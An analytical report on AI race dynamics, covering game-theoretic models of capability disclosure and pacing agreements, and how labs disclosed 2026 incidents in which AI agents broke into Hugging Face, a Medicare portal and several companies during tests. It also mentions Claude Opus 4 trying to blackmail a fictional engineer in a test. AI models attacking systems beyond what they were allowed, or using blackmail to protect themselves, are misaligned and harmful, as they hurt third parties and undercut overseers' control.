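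Release should also be compared with publishing the level. If p is 80%, releasing Heron has an expected benefit of 50 × 0.8 − 150 × 0.2 = 10, which is better than silence, but publishing the level has an expected benefit of 30 × 0.8 − 10 × 0.2 = 22. Release is the better of the two only when p exceeds 87.5%. Publishing the method is never better than publishing the level in this example, because it does more harm and the suppliers gain nothing from it. A lab that defends a release by saying that rivals probably have the capability has shown, at best, that release is better than silence.

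Christiano's argument adds a benefit that doesn't depend on rivals, such as governments preparing earlier. If this benefit is worth 5, the threshold for publishing the level falls from 25% to 12.5%. If it is worth more than 10, Northgate should publish the level even if Northgate is certain that nobody else has the capability.

The numbers are invented, and real estimates would be very uncertain. The harm from private use also varies with the rival, so a lab would need a separate p for each kind of rival.

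### How a lab could overstate p

Suppose Northgate actually thinks p is 40%, so publishing the method would do net harm of 12. But the paper would help with recruitment, and the chief executive wants it out before a conference. If Northgate announces that p is 60%, publication appears to do net good of 2. No outsider can refute that estimate, because the evidence is inside other companies. OpenAI's rule for relaxing its safeguards depends on a rival's release, which outsiders can check in a way they can't check private use.

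Northgate can even mislead people without giving a false number. Imagine that it has five rivals, and that each independently has a 20% chance of having the capability. The chance that at least one of them has it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, so Northgate can truthfully say that a rival probably has it already. That seems to clear the 57% threshold. But on average four of the five don't have it, and publication would inform all four. If the harms divide equally among the five, each rival accounts for 6 of the benefit and 8 of the cost, and publishing the method does expected net harm of

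5 × (0.8 × 8 − 0.2 × 6) = 26.

The word "soon" is just as flexible. It can describe a rival that will have the capability next week or one that will have it in two years, but publication gives the first rival the capability only a week early and the second two years early.

A lab that prefers secrecy has the opposite incentive. It can claim that nobody else is close, so any disclosure would only spread the danger. But a company can't consistently tell investors that it has a long lead and tell the public that its rivals have already caught up. Outsiders can also look at what a lab discloses first. If Northgate is really worried about poisoners using a competitor's model, it will tell chemical suppliers what to look for before it offers Heron for download.

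## What race models say about seeing a rival's progress

Publishing a capability level can change what rivals do even if it teaches them nothing about the method. Suppose Northgate, the hypothetical lab, announces that Heron's procedures work in 62 of 100 trials. A competitor whose model succeeds in 20 may decide it can't catch up and go back to testing properly, while one whose model succeeds in 61 may cancel its last month of testing to get ahead. Economists, political scientists and philosophers have modeled this problem mathematically and reached opposite conclusions about whether a race is safer when labs know each other's levels.

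### When the best score always wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents a model that later work builds on. In it, n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score always wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

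A team that builds a working AI gets 1, and a disaster leaves everyone with 0. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster, and if e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. When μ is large, skill matters more than recklessness, because dropping every precaution adds at most one point to a score.

The teams' choices depend on what they know:

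- If no team knows any capability, including its own, each chooses s = μ/(en).
- If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1).
- If every team knows every capability, the leader chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team.

In each case s can't go above 1. The last formula gives the highest s the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake. To win, the second team must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, so winning is worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The two are equal when s = Δ/e, and if the leader were any more careful, the second team would do better by overtaking. With e at 1 and a lead Δ of 0.3, the leader accepts a 70% chance of disaster. If the top two teams are level, disaster is almost certain.

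For μ = 2 and e = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each lab knows | Two labs | Five labs |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every lab's capability | 42% | 67% |

In a model of a race between two labs, disaster becomes more likely as the labs learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. A lab that knows neither its own capability nor its rival's can't tell whether cutting corners would win it the race, so it mostly avoids cutting them. A lab that knows only its own capability takes big risks if it is weak, but a weak lab wins only when its rival is weak too. When both labs know each other's capabilities, the leader takes risks whenever the other is close, even if both are strong. Two labs are close more often than they are both weak, and the difference grows as capability matters more to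 winning. When μ, which measures how much capability matters, is 4, the chance of disaster is 8% if the labs know only their own capabilities and 23% if they also know each other's.

The ranking of information conditions by risk can change when labs care less about losing. With two labs, e = 0.5 and μ = 0.5, the risk is 78% if each lab knows only its own capability and 67% if everything is public. In this case, weak labs that guess they are behind add more risk than close rivals competing over a narrow lead.

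In every case, complete ignorance is at least as safe as the alternatives. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers in 2013 were close to that state, since they knew their resources but not how hard AI would be or which approach would produce it. No frontier lab is that ignorant in 2026, but a lab can still decide whether its rivals know only their own capability levels or everyone's.

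### When luck can decide the race

A team with a tiny lead doesn't always finish first. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of the earlier set-up but let the weaker side win sometimes. They write about two states racing for a military technology such as advanced AI. If k is a side's capability minus its safety, side i wins with probability

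e^(m·kᵢ) / (e^(m·kᵢ) + e^(m·kⱼ)).

(Here e is the base of natural logarithms, not enmity.) The number m is the race's decisiveness. When m is 0, each side has an even chance of winning whatever it does. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning if m is 1, 65% if m is 6 and 99% if m is 50. As m grows without limit, the race approaches the earlier one, in which the higher score always wins.

The danger of two labs learning that they are level depends on the race's decisiveness, m. The model's payoffs imply that two labs that know they are exactly level each choose a safety level of 2/(ηm), up to a maximum of 1, where η is enmity. With η at 0.9, they choose the maximum of 1 if m is 2, 0.37 if m is 6, and 0.04 if m is 50. When m is low, the race depends heavily on luck, so a level lab that skips its tests only slightly improves its chance of winning but greatly increases the chance of disaster.

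Public knowledge of capabilities also has a benefit that doesn't depend on luck. Labs that are far apart learn how large the gap is and compete less. Without that knowledge, a lab with low capability assumes it is probably behind and cuts corners to catch up. In an uncertain race, such a lab sometimes wins. As m falls from a high value, close rivals that know each other's capability quickly become careful, while labs that know only their own change much less.

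In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with η = 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, the two effects balance at m = 6. Below that, a race with public capabilities is safer than one where each side knows only its own. Above it, the public race is the most dangerous of the three. The threshold of 6 is specific to these settings, but in general, publishing capability levels is the most dangerous option only in a highly decisive race.

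They expect decisiveness to be low when a technology is new and researchers are still looking for an approach that works, and high when the next version improves on an existing one. Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1939–40, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing major results on fission. By 1942, the American and British governments had a much better idea of the remaining steps, and the United States was concealing results and spending heavily to build the bomb first.

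The danger also grows if the loser can cause a disaster, for example by testing a half-finished system. Each side then bears more of the consequences of the other's carelessness and gets less benefit from its own care. Weak sides become more careful, because their choices now matter even if they lose, but strong sides reduce their care by more than weak sides increase theirs.

The historical support is thin. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and American intelligence believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built quickly in response, which fits the prediction that a side takes risks when it thinks it is behind. But by 1961 the Americans had learned that they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4, and they still built more than 1,000 by 1965. That doesn't fit the prediction that a country relaxes when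 it learns it has a large lead. The episode does illustrate the danger of claims that nobody can check, since a lab that exaggerates its capabilities may frighten its rivals into cutting corners.

Sputnik is a better fit. The Soviet launch in October 1957 revealed that the two countries were close. The United States then gave priority to its neglected satellite programme and reached orbit four months later. In a plain-language summary of their work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager warn against relying too much on any one model, including their own.

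### Pacts between labs that can see each other

In both models, each side chooses its safety level once, and no one can offer to slow down if a rival does. Knowing a rival's level may be more useful when labs can make agreements. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds an agreement to Armstrong's race. Every lab promises to give away a fraction τ of its winnings if it earns an enormous profit from AI. The losing labs value some of the causes that receive this money, so losing is less bad for them.

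The variable w measures how bad a lab thinks it is for money to go to those causes, on the same scale as e. The pact then multiplies enmity by (1 − τ)/(1 − τw). If the labs promise half their winnings (τ = 0.5) and w is 0.4, enmity falls from 1 to 0.625, and a leader who is 0.3 ahead raises its safety from 0.3 to 0.48. Bova and colleagues find that the range of pacts all labs would accept is often wider once they know each other's capabilities. The same knowledge that makes close rivals reckless can therefore give them a stronger reason to sign, although the pact works only if the winner keeps its promise.

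### Deployment lag and the temptation to cheat

A more immediate problem with a pact to slow down is that a lab can break it internally long before outsiders see the result. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyses this case. It came out in September, shortly after Amodei called on the industry to pace frontier development.

In one race model, two firms each choose a development speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1. A disaster can strike only when the most advanced deployed AI model exceeds the level that safety research can handle, and it ends both firms' profits permanently. A firm's profit grows with its own deployed capability and shrinks with its rival's. Each firm sees the capability of its rival's internal model only when the rival deploys it, after a lag L.

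The values below are invented for illustration.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| α | Rate at which a firm's own capability raises its profit | 0.6 |
| β | Rate at which its rival's capability lowers its profit | 0.4 |
| g | Speed of safety progress | 0.5 |
| r | Rate at which firms discount future profit | 0.3 |
| λ | Hazard, the rate at which disaster strikes once capability is ahead of safety | 0.2 at first |

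If both firms pace, they advance at speed g forever and run no risk. Each firm's total future profit, measured in multiples of its profit at the start, is

P(0) = 1/[r − g(α − β)] = 1/(0.3 − 0.1) = 5.

Now suppose one firm secretly races. Its rival keeps pacing for a period L, notices, and then races too. The cheater gets

B(L) = ∫₀ᴸ e^(−(r − α + βg)s − Λ(s)) ds + e^(β(1 − g)L) · ∫_L^∞ e^(−(r − α + β)s − Λ(s)) ds,

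where s is the time since the cheater's faster progress began to reach the market and Λ(s) is the hazard that has built up by then. The first integral covers the period when the rival hasn't noticed, and the second covers the open race that follows. The factor in front of the second integral represents the lasting value of the head start.

With a constant hazard of 0.2, Λ(s) is 0.2s and the expression simplifies to

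B(L) = 10 − 6.67e^(−0.1L).

If there is no lag, cheating is worth 3.33, compared with 5 for pacing. The value of cheating rises with the lag and reaches 5 at L ≈ 2.88, so pacing can last only if the lag is no longer than that. At that lag, the cheater builds a lead of 1.44 units of capability before its rival reacts. In the race that follows, it earns 78% more until disaster strikes than it would if the two were level.

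A lower hazard makes cheating more attractive. At 0.12 the longest lag that allows pacing falls to about 0.50.

| Hazard | Longest lag at which the firms can pace |
|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | None |
| 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 2.88 |
| 0.28 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 or more | Any |

Fudenberg and Koh prove that there are always three such cases. With a constant hazard, the boundaries between them are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, or 0.1 and 0.3 in this example. Below the lower boundary, both firms would rather race openly than pace, so seeing each other makes no difference. Above the upper boundary, racing is so dangerous that a firm prefers to pace even if its rival would never retaliate, so it doesn't matter how much the firms can hide. The lag determines the outcome only between the two boundaries.

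In that middle case, the firms rely on a threat. Each paces as long as everything it has seen is consistent with its rival pacing, and races forever once it sees otherwise. A longer lag delays the punishment and increases the lead that the cheater keeps.

The unit of time is arbitrary. If it is a year, 2.88 means nearly three years, and the 30% discount rate and the hazard are yearly. If it is a month, 2.88 means nearly three months, and both rates are monthly. So 2.88 can't be compared with the six weeks or more that Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview before announcing it. The important comparison is between the two hazards. Cutting the hazard from 0.2 to 0.12 shortens the tolerable lag by more than four-fifths.

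Early disclosure helps because it lets rivals see a model before customers can buy it. If the hazard is 0.12 and labs keep models internal for two units of time, pacing fails. If they also reveal each model's level to one another within half a unit, pacing becomes possible without earlier releases. Each firm can gain by committing to this disclosure, since the commitment reassures its rival. An embedded evaluator could check that firms comply.

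Faster safety research could have the same effect. If g were 0.8 instead of 0.5, the boundaries would fall to 0.04 and 0.12, and a hazard of 0.12 would allow pacing at any lag.

Transparency makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it, because both firms racing is also an equilibrium, whatever the lag. If one firm is going to race regardless, the other loses profit by slowing down and doesn't reduce the danger, because the racing firm sets the frontier.

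### When faster news makes things worse

Shortening the lag never hurts in that model, but it can in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a model by the same economists in which two firms decide when to stop development permanently. Development itself creates the danger, so the danger ends once both firms have stopped, and each keeps earning from the technology it already has.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends no later than the point at which a firm would stop even if it believed its rival would never advance further. The firm that stops first knows that the other will see this and stop too.

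If news of a rival's progress takes time to arrive, the firm that stops first falls behind while its rival carries on and the danger continues. When the delay is long enough, neither firm has a reason to stop, so both racing until disaster is an equilibrium. In the paper's numerical example, this happens once the average delay exceeds 15 units of time. With a shorter delay, both firms always stop eventually, although each would like the other to stop first. When the delay is short enough, the distance they overshoot on average is at most roughly proportional to the delay.

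The result changes again if the firms distrust each other. Suppose each thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is the kind of firm that would ever stop. In another of the paper's examples, faster news has these effects:

- If news takes more than about 2.3 units of time on average, the firms can still coordinate by stopping on the same date. Waiting for proof that the other has stopped would take too long to be worthwhile.
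- If it takes between about 0.56 and 2.3, each prefers to wait for proof. The common date then no longer works, and they always race until disaster.
- If it takes less than about 0.56, going first becomes worthwhile, because a rival that is willing to stop will quickly see the news and follow.

A partial improvement in monitoring can therefore be worse than none. This result depends on the assumption that a lab that stops cannot restart. A later version of the paper defends the assumption by arguing that rebuilding teams and infrastructure may cost too much. But OpenAI paused training twice in 2026 and resumed within weeks each time, which looks more like the pacing model, where a lab that has slowed down can speed up again. *Racing to Ruin* may be the better guide when a lab abandons a line of research and lets its staff leave.

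### More labs

The number of labs also affects the risk in the original model. With public capabilities, going from two labs to five raises the risk from 42% to 67% in the example above. If each lab knows only its own capability, extra labs can make the race safer when skill matters a lot. With e = 0.5 and μ = 4, for example, the risk falls from 4.7% with two labs to 4.0% with five. This happens because only weak labs take risks, and a weak lab is less likely to beat four others than one.

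Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In their model, when the same total is spread over more firms, the industry moves resources from safety to speed, so artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. If there are enough firms, they keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win.

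Extra money or computing power always speeds up the race, but its effect on risk depends on the number of firms. With few firms it can reduce the risk, because they spend some of it on safety, but with many firms it increases the risk.

This model bears on disclosure through commitments, though it isn't mainly about what firms know. If one firm convincingly commits to moving more slowly, its competitors slow down too. They have to know about the commitment to respond to it, so quiet restraint like Anthropic's with Claude in 2022 wouldn't have this effect.

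### Which assumptions fit the labs

The models' conclusions differ largely because labs in them use information about a rival's progress for different purposes. In Armstrong's race, a lab uses its rival's capability level only to decide how much safety to give up. In the pacing model, a lab uses it to check whether its rival is keeping to an understanding. Publishing capability levels therefore appears most dangerous in a decisive race between close rivals with no such understanding, and most useful when labs would all like to slow down but fear that others will cheat.

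Some labs say they are in the second situation. Fudenberg and Koh recount an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 in which Hassabis said he thought he would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. These statements don't commit either lab to anything. Still, the main labs watch each other's releases and react within days or weeks, so a model in which each side chooses once without responding to the other leaves out much of what they do.

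It is harder to judge how decisive the race is. No lab has led for long, so a small lead doesn't seem to decide the race yet. On Emery-Xu's account, that favours publishing capability levels. But labs can now predict fairly well what a larger training run will achieve, and an AI that greatly speeds up AI research might turn a small lead into a permanent one. If so, it would become more dangerous for close rivals to see each other's progress, and a verified agreement would become more valuable. Labs would then do better to agree on pacing before showing each other everything.

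Three other assumptions fit poorly:

- **Everyone agrees on the danger.** In the worked example, a lab that puts the hazard at 0.08 prefers to race even with no lag, while one that puts it at 0.2 prefers to pace. Showing them each other's models wouldn't settle the difference unless it changed their estimates.
- **Only deployed models are dangerous.** OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face involved unreleased models. If internal models can cause disasters, secret racing is more dangerous for the cheater too, which might discourage it. But an internal model that speeds up research also gives the cheater a bigger lead than the calculation allows.
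- **There are two firms.** A lab in 2026 has to watch at least half a dozen competitors in two countries, and a single one that refuses to slow down can keep the frontier moving.

The most serious omission from Armstrong's, Emery-Xu's and Fudenberg and Koh's models is that seeing a competitor's level can help a lab raise its own. GPT-3's results, for example, showed Google and DeepMind what was worth building. Suppose the leader in Armstrong's race is ahead by 0.5, and publishing its results helps the second lab narrow the gap to 0.2. With e at 1, the leader's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.2.

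The models also treat a published level as exact and true. Real labs choose which scores to publish, and a flattering score can make a rival think it is further behind than it really is. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, that belief makes a weaker side reckless, so selective disclosure could be more dangerous than disclosing everything or nothing.

Nobody has measured enmity, decisiveness or the hazard for real labs, or shown how a lab's spending on safety changes when it learns a rival's level. The release of ChatGPT is the closest thing to a natural experiment, but it is ambiguous. OpenAI rushed the release because it feared a rival's chatbot. If it had known exactly how good the unreleased Claude was, it might have slowed down or hurried even more. Labs could supply some of the missing evidence by publishing when they finished training each model, how long they tested it, and whether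 they shortened the tests after a competitor's announcement.

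## How labs disclose incidents, and why rivals doubt warnings

Labs choose which benchmark scores to publish, but an accident can reveal a model's capabilities at a time the lab didn't choose. Suppose Northgate, the hypothetical lab, reports that its model Heron ordered reagents one night without approval. Regulators learn from the report that Northgate's controls failed, and competitors also learn that Heron can find a supplier, place an order and get it past the purchasing department.

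Real incident reports reveal capability in the same way. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that an internal-only research prototype led the July attack, alongside GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's account therefore disclosed an unreleased model and one of its capabilities. Good Morning America quoted the company's main lesson, that safety must keep pace with "rapidly advancing capabilities", a phrase that could also serve as marketing.

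Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude got into the systems of three real organisations during tests of its hacking skills. These incidents also involved an unreleased model. Anthropic stressed that Claude used only basic techniques, unlike OpenAI's models, and that the newest of the three models involved stopped once it realised its target was real. This makes Claude look better behaved than OpenAI's models, but also less capable. Anthropic cautioned that three isolated incidents aren't a controlled comparison.

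### The price of speaking and of silence

A lab that reports an incident can lose customers. In *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*, Osmonbekov (2026) quotes the analyst Patrick Moorhead, who thought that the break-ins had eroded trust in frontier models and that companies were giving security more weight when choosing a supplier.

Disclosing an incident can also bring in politicians. Two days after Meta admitted that its model had hacked a company, US senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Zuckerberg. She thanked Meta for sharing its findings, then asked for complete transcripts, an account of how the model's training differed from that of the public version, and details of any earlier incidents Meta hadn't disclosed. Some of those answers would also interest Meta's rivals. In Australia, an inquiry was to examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges,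 according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026).

A lab has a financial reason to hide an incident when it is unlikely to be caught. Suppose disclosing an incident would cost Northgate $10 million in lost contracts, and getting caught hiding it would cost $40 million. If the chance of exposure is 10%, hiding it costs $4 million on average, so Northgate stays quiet. Then a competitor reports a similar incident. Northgate's report would now be less remarkable and cost only $6 million. Journalists and senators have also started questioning every lab, which raises the chance of exposure to 30%. Hiding the incident now costs $12 million on average, so Northgate discloses it. A leak would also lead Northgate to disclose, because it makes exposure almost certain.

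### Five incidents in 2026

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked whether the attack had affected its data. On 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents were responsible, and it said so publicly a day later.

Anthropic responded by checking 141,006 of its own test runs. Meta's case came out through Mann's article in The Information, *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, which cited unnamed people familiar with the matter. Meta confirmed the story. Google confirmed its case only after The Wall Street Journal asked about it. The fifth incident involved an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

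| Incident | Event | Lab learned of it | Notice to those affected | Public disclosure | Who spoke first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July at its height | 20 July | Hugging Face already knew of the attack | Attack on 16 July, OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face |
| Anthropic: three organisations | April at the earliest | 24 July | 27 July, though one was hard to reach | 30 July | Anthropic |
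| Meta: one company | Not public | Probably late July | Not public | 5 August | The Information |
| Google: three companies | May | Late July | Date not public | 18 September | The Wall Street Journal |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | Australia's prime minister |

The Medicare dates are Australian dates and come mostly from documents tabled in parliament, which Information Age summarises in *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. KBIA dates the breach to July, but the documents date it to June.

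| Incident | Event to discovery | Discovery to notice | Discovery to public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 7–9 days | None needed | 1 day |
| Anthropic | About 3–4 months for the earliest | 3 days | 6 days |
| Meta | Unknown | Unknown | Probably 1–2 weeks |
| Google | About 2–3 months | Unknown | 7–8 weeks |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days | At least 43 days |

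The labs were slow to notice what their models had done. Only the attack on Hugging Face was discovered within days, and Hugging Face disclosed it publicly before OpenAI knew of its own involvement. The first two organisations Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed anything either.

The labs differed widely in what they disclosed once they knew about the incidents. Google told the affected companies and the federal authorities, but not the public. According to Willison, Google explained that Gemini had done no harm and had stopped as soon as it recognised a real company. Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* adds that Google compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which companies pay outsiders to find flaws. But bug bounty participants have the owner's permission. Anthropic reported an incident involving its newest model, although that model had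 also stopped by itself, and a worse one in which Claude reached several hundred rows of a company's data.

OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack within a day, when the attack was already public. It took at least 29 days to tell Australia about the Medicare portal, when hardly anyone outside the company could have known. This difference fits the idea that labs disclose incidents when exposure is likely, but there is a more innocent explanation. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the case emerged from a review OpenAI began after the Hugging Face attack. The review covered billions of runs, so someone may have logged the case in August without realizing it was urgent. The portal held no patient records, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor.

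On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for reporting its models' misbehaviour, with six reports that didn't include the Medicare case. According to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, cases that affect third parties go on a "Slow Track" for security reasons. Security is a sensible reason to delay public disclosure, but it doesn't explain a month's delay in privately telling the owner, which can't fix a flaw it doesn't know about. Altman acknowledged that OpenAI's protocols had fallen short.

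The government was slow as well. OpenAI's email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where it sat for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days after it arrived. The tabled messages show that staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready.

### Did the labs follow one another?

Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's admission, says the admission prompted the review, and urged other labs to do the same. Meta could then describe its own incident as similar to ones other companies had already reported, which made it easier to admit. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) compared Meta's incident with the two earlier cases.

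But the sequence doesn't prove that rivals' disclosures caused the later ones. Anthropic, Meta and Google had all used the same outside tester, Irregular, and the same kind of mistake had left their models connected to the internet. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Irregular notified all the relevant labs in late July, so the cases would have surfaced at about the same time even if the labs had ignored one another. Two rivals had disclosed incidents by the end of July and a third did soon after, but Google said nothing publicly until a newspaper contacted it.

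The table also contains only incidents that became public. A lab that has never reported an incident may have contained its models well, or it may never have reread its transcripts. Five cases, two of them from one company, are too few to show that competition generally speeds up disclosure.

Outside investigators can make a lab's account easier to believe. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning, and METR called this an excellent precedent. But OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, although the activity that led to the attack had begun in May. OpenAI covered the earlier period itself, and its report was unflattering. The headline of Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) was based on the company's own findings.

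### A model of warnings that fail

A warning about what a future model might do is much easier to doubt than a report of an incident, which has already happened and which somebody outside the lab can often confirm. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, studies two competing labs that each have a private system for detecting danger. Each lab decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

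In the model, labs fall into a "hysteresis trap", where they set too high a risk threshold for acting because they fear losing their place in the race. (Hysteresis is the tendency of a system to stay in its old state after conditions have changed.) Labs in the model can also destroy trust in shared evidence by disclosing selectively to make a danger look more severe.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Let q be the chance that a danger is real. If the danger is real and neither Northgate nor its competitor does a safety project, each lab loses 100 in the disaster. The project costs a lab 10 and removes the half of the danger that comes from its own models. If only one lab does the project, it also loses customers worth 30, and its competitor gains 10 from them.

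- If both labs do the project, each pays 10. If neither does, each expects to lose 100q. Acting together is better for both if q is above 10%.
- If Northgate acts alone, it expects to lose 40 + 50q, which is less than 100q only if q is above 80%.
- If its competitor is already acting, Northgate pays 10 to join in and expects to lose 50q − 10 if it doesn't. Joining is better if q is above 40%.

Suppose both labs begin with q at 20%, and then an alarm goes off in one of Northgate's tests. The test raises an alarm 80% of the time when the danger is real and 10% of the time when it isn't, so Northgate's estimate rises to

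(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 67%.

This result is frightening, but it is below the 80% Northgate would need to act alone. If its competitor believed the evidence, both could act together and neither would want to drop out.

But the competitor doesn't know how many tests Northgate ran. If Northgate ran twenty independent tests and showed only the one that raised an alarm, the competitor's estimate should rise only from 20% to 22%, because even a harmless model sets off at least one of twenty alarms 88% of the time. If the competitor thinks one test and twenty tests are equally likely, its estimate is 32%, too low for it to join in. The warning then fails even if Northgate ran only one test and reported it honestly.

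The competitor can check the warning by running its own test. If that test also raises an alarm, the competitor's estimate rises from 32% to 79%, and joint action becomes possible again. This matches the paper's conclusion that a warning is most credible when rivals are close to verifying the evidence themselves. This is a problem for the leading lab, which probably sees a new danger first, before anyone else has a model capable enough to show it. An embedded evaluator, which Fudenberg and Koh suggest for tracking internal research, could help. The paper also assesses whether labs could game current warning systems and offers a procedure for scoring warnings.

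*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which is about states racing to build superintelligence, is more hopeful. It describes the race as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to. The example is such a dilemma when q is between 40% and 80%. The paper argues that verification can be far from perfect and still be enough, because a race would be so much worse than cooperation. But its example of something easy to verify is the construction of huge data centers, whereas outsiders can't see a model's dangerous behaviour in a private test.

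*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) predicts that even a real accident, if limited, would hardly slow racers when the winner takes nearly everything, although it would make them think the danger is greater. It could even speed up a racer that rates its own chances above its rival's. In this model, a disaster helps only if it is bad enough to change the payoffs, for example by making governments impose liability.

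The response to the Hugging Face attack only partly fits this. Before any new liability law, OpenAI paused some of its training, and Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. But OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra within eight weeks of the attack.

### The charge that warnings are marketing

Critics of the labs have the same suspicion as Northgate's competitor. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain, told the Australian Financial Review in October 2023 that some large companies were stirring up fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI. That month Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of lobbying for rules that would leave a few companies in control. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to shape regulation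 in its own favor. LeCun repeated his charge the next month, after Anthropic reported that Chinese state-backed hackers had used Claude for espionage.

Hassabis replied that he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments. Amodei answered Sacks by pointing out that Anthropic had supported exempting companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from California's AI safety law. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told Ng that he had left Google to speak freely about the danger. Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, also denied that the warnings were a stunt. Hinton and Coxon are more persuasive than a chief executive because they gave up well-paid jobs and don't gain from an employer's sales.

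The charge combines two claims, the first of which is that labs exaggerate the danger. The incidents of 2026 weaken this claim, because four of the five were revealed by a victim, two news organisations and a prime minister, none of whom do marketing for the labs. But the incidents show only what certain models did in tests and research, often without their usual safeguards, so LeCun could accept every date in the table and still think that predictions of catastrophe are wrong.

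The critics' other claim, that the rules would favour incumbents, could be true even if every warning is sincere. A compliance programme that costs $5 million a year would take 0.01% of the revenue of a lab that earns $50 billion, and half the revenue of a start-up that earns $10 million. The exemption Amodei mentioned helps the start-up but not a large company that publishes open weights and can't control what people do with them. The critics have commercial interests too. Ng invests in start-ups, and Meta was publishing its best models when LeCun made the accusation in 2023.

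A lab can reduce rivals' suspicion of its warnings by announcing its tests in advance and publishing every result, or by giving something up, as OpenAI did when it paused some internal work after its warning about Astra.

### Safety research that stays inside the lab

Labs also withhold research that could make everyone's models safer. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote in July 2025 that the company did more safety work than outsiders might think but hadn't published most of it.

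Much of the reason labs don't publish more is probably mundane. Writing a paper takes weeks, and many results are too small to justify the effort. Some research is also risky to share, because a description of how to get around a model's safeguards helps attackers, and a better way to supervise a model may make it more capable. People at Anthropic have described weighing a paper's usefulness against the work it takes.

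Labs also have commercial reasons to withhold findings. A lab may want to keep a reliability technique as a selling point, or fear that a worrying result will attract regulators or make it look worse than labs that never ran the test. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 had tried to blackmail a fictional engineer in a test, and much of the press coverage treated this as a problem with Claude. A month later, a wider Anthropic study found that leading models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek often did the same in a similar set-up. Hauke Sandhaus and colleagues found in 2025 that makers of driverless cars were similarly reluctant to share crash data, partly because they saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage.

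Customers don't correct this. A bank will pay for a model that makes fewer mistakes with its accounts, but has little reason to pay extra for a slightly lower risk of a catastrophe that would affect everyone.

A lab has a reason to share safety information with rivals because their accidents can hurt it too. Suppose each of five labs has a 4% chance of causing a disaster that harms all of them, and one of them finds a technique that halves its own risk. If it keeps the technique to itself, the chance of at least one disaster falls from 18.5% to 16.8%. If it shares the technique and all five use it, the chance falls to 9.6%.

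Irregular's mistake, for example, affected a test of Claude in April and tests of Gemini in May. If someone had noticed the first incident at once and warned everyone who used the same tester, the Gemini break-ins might not have happened.

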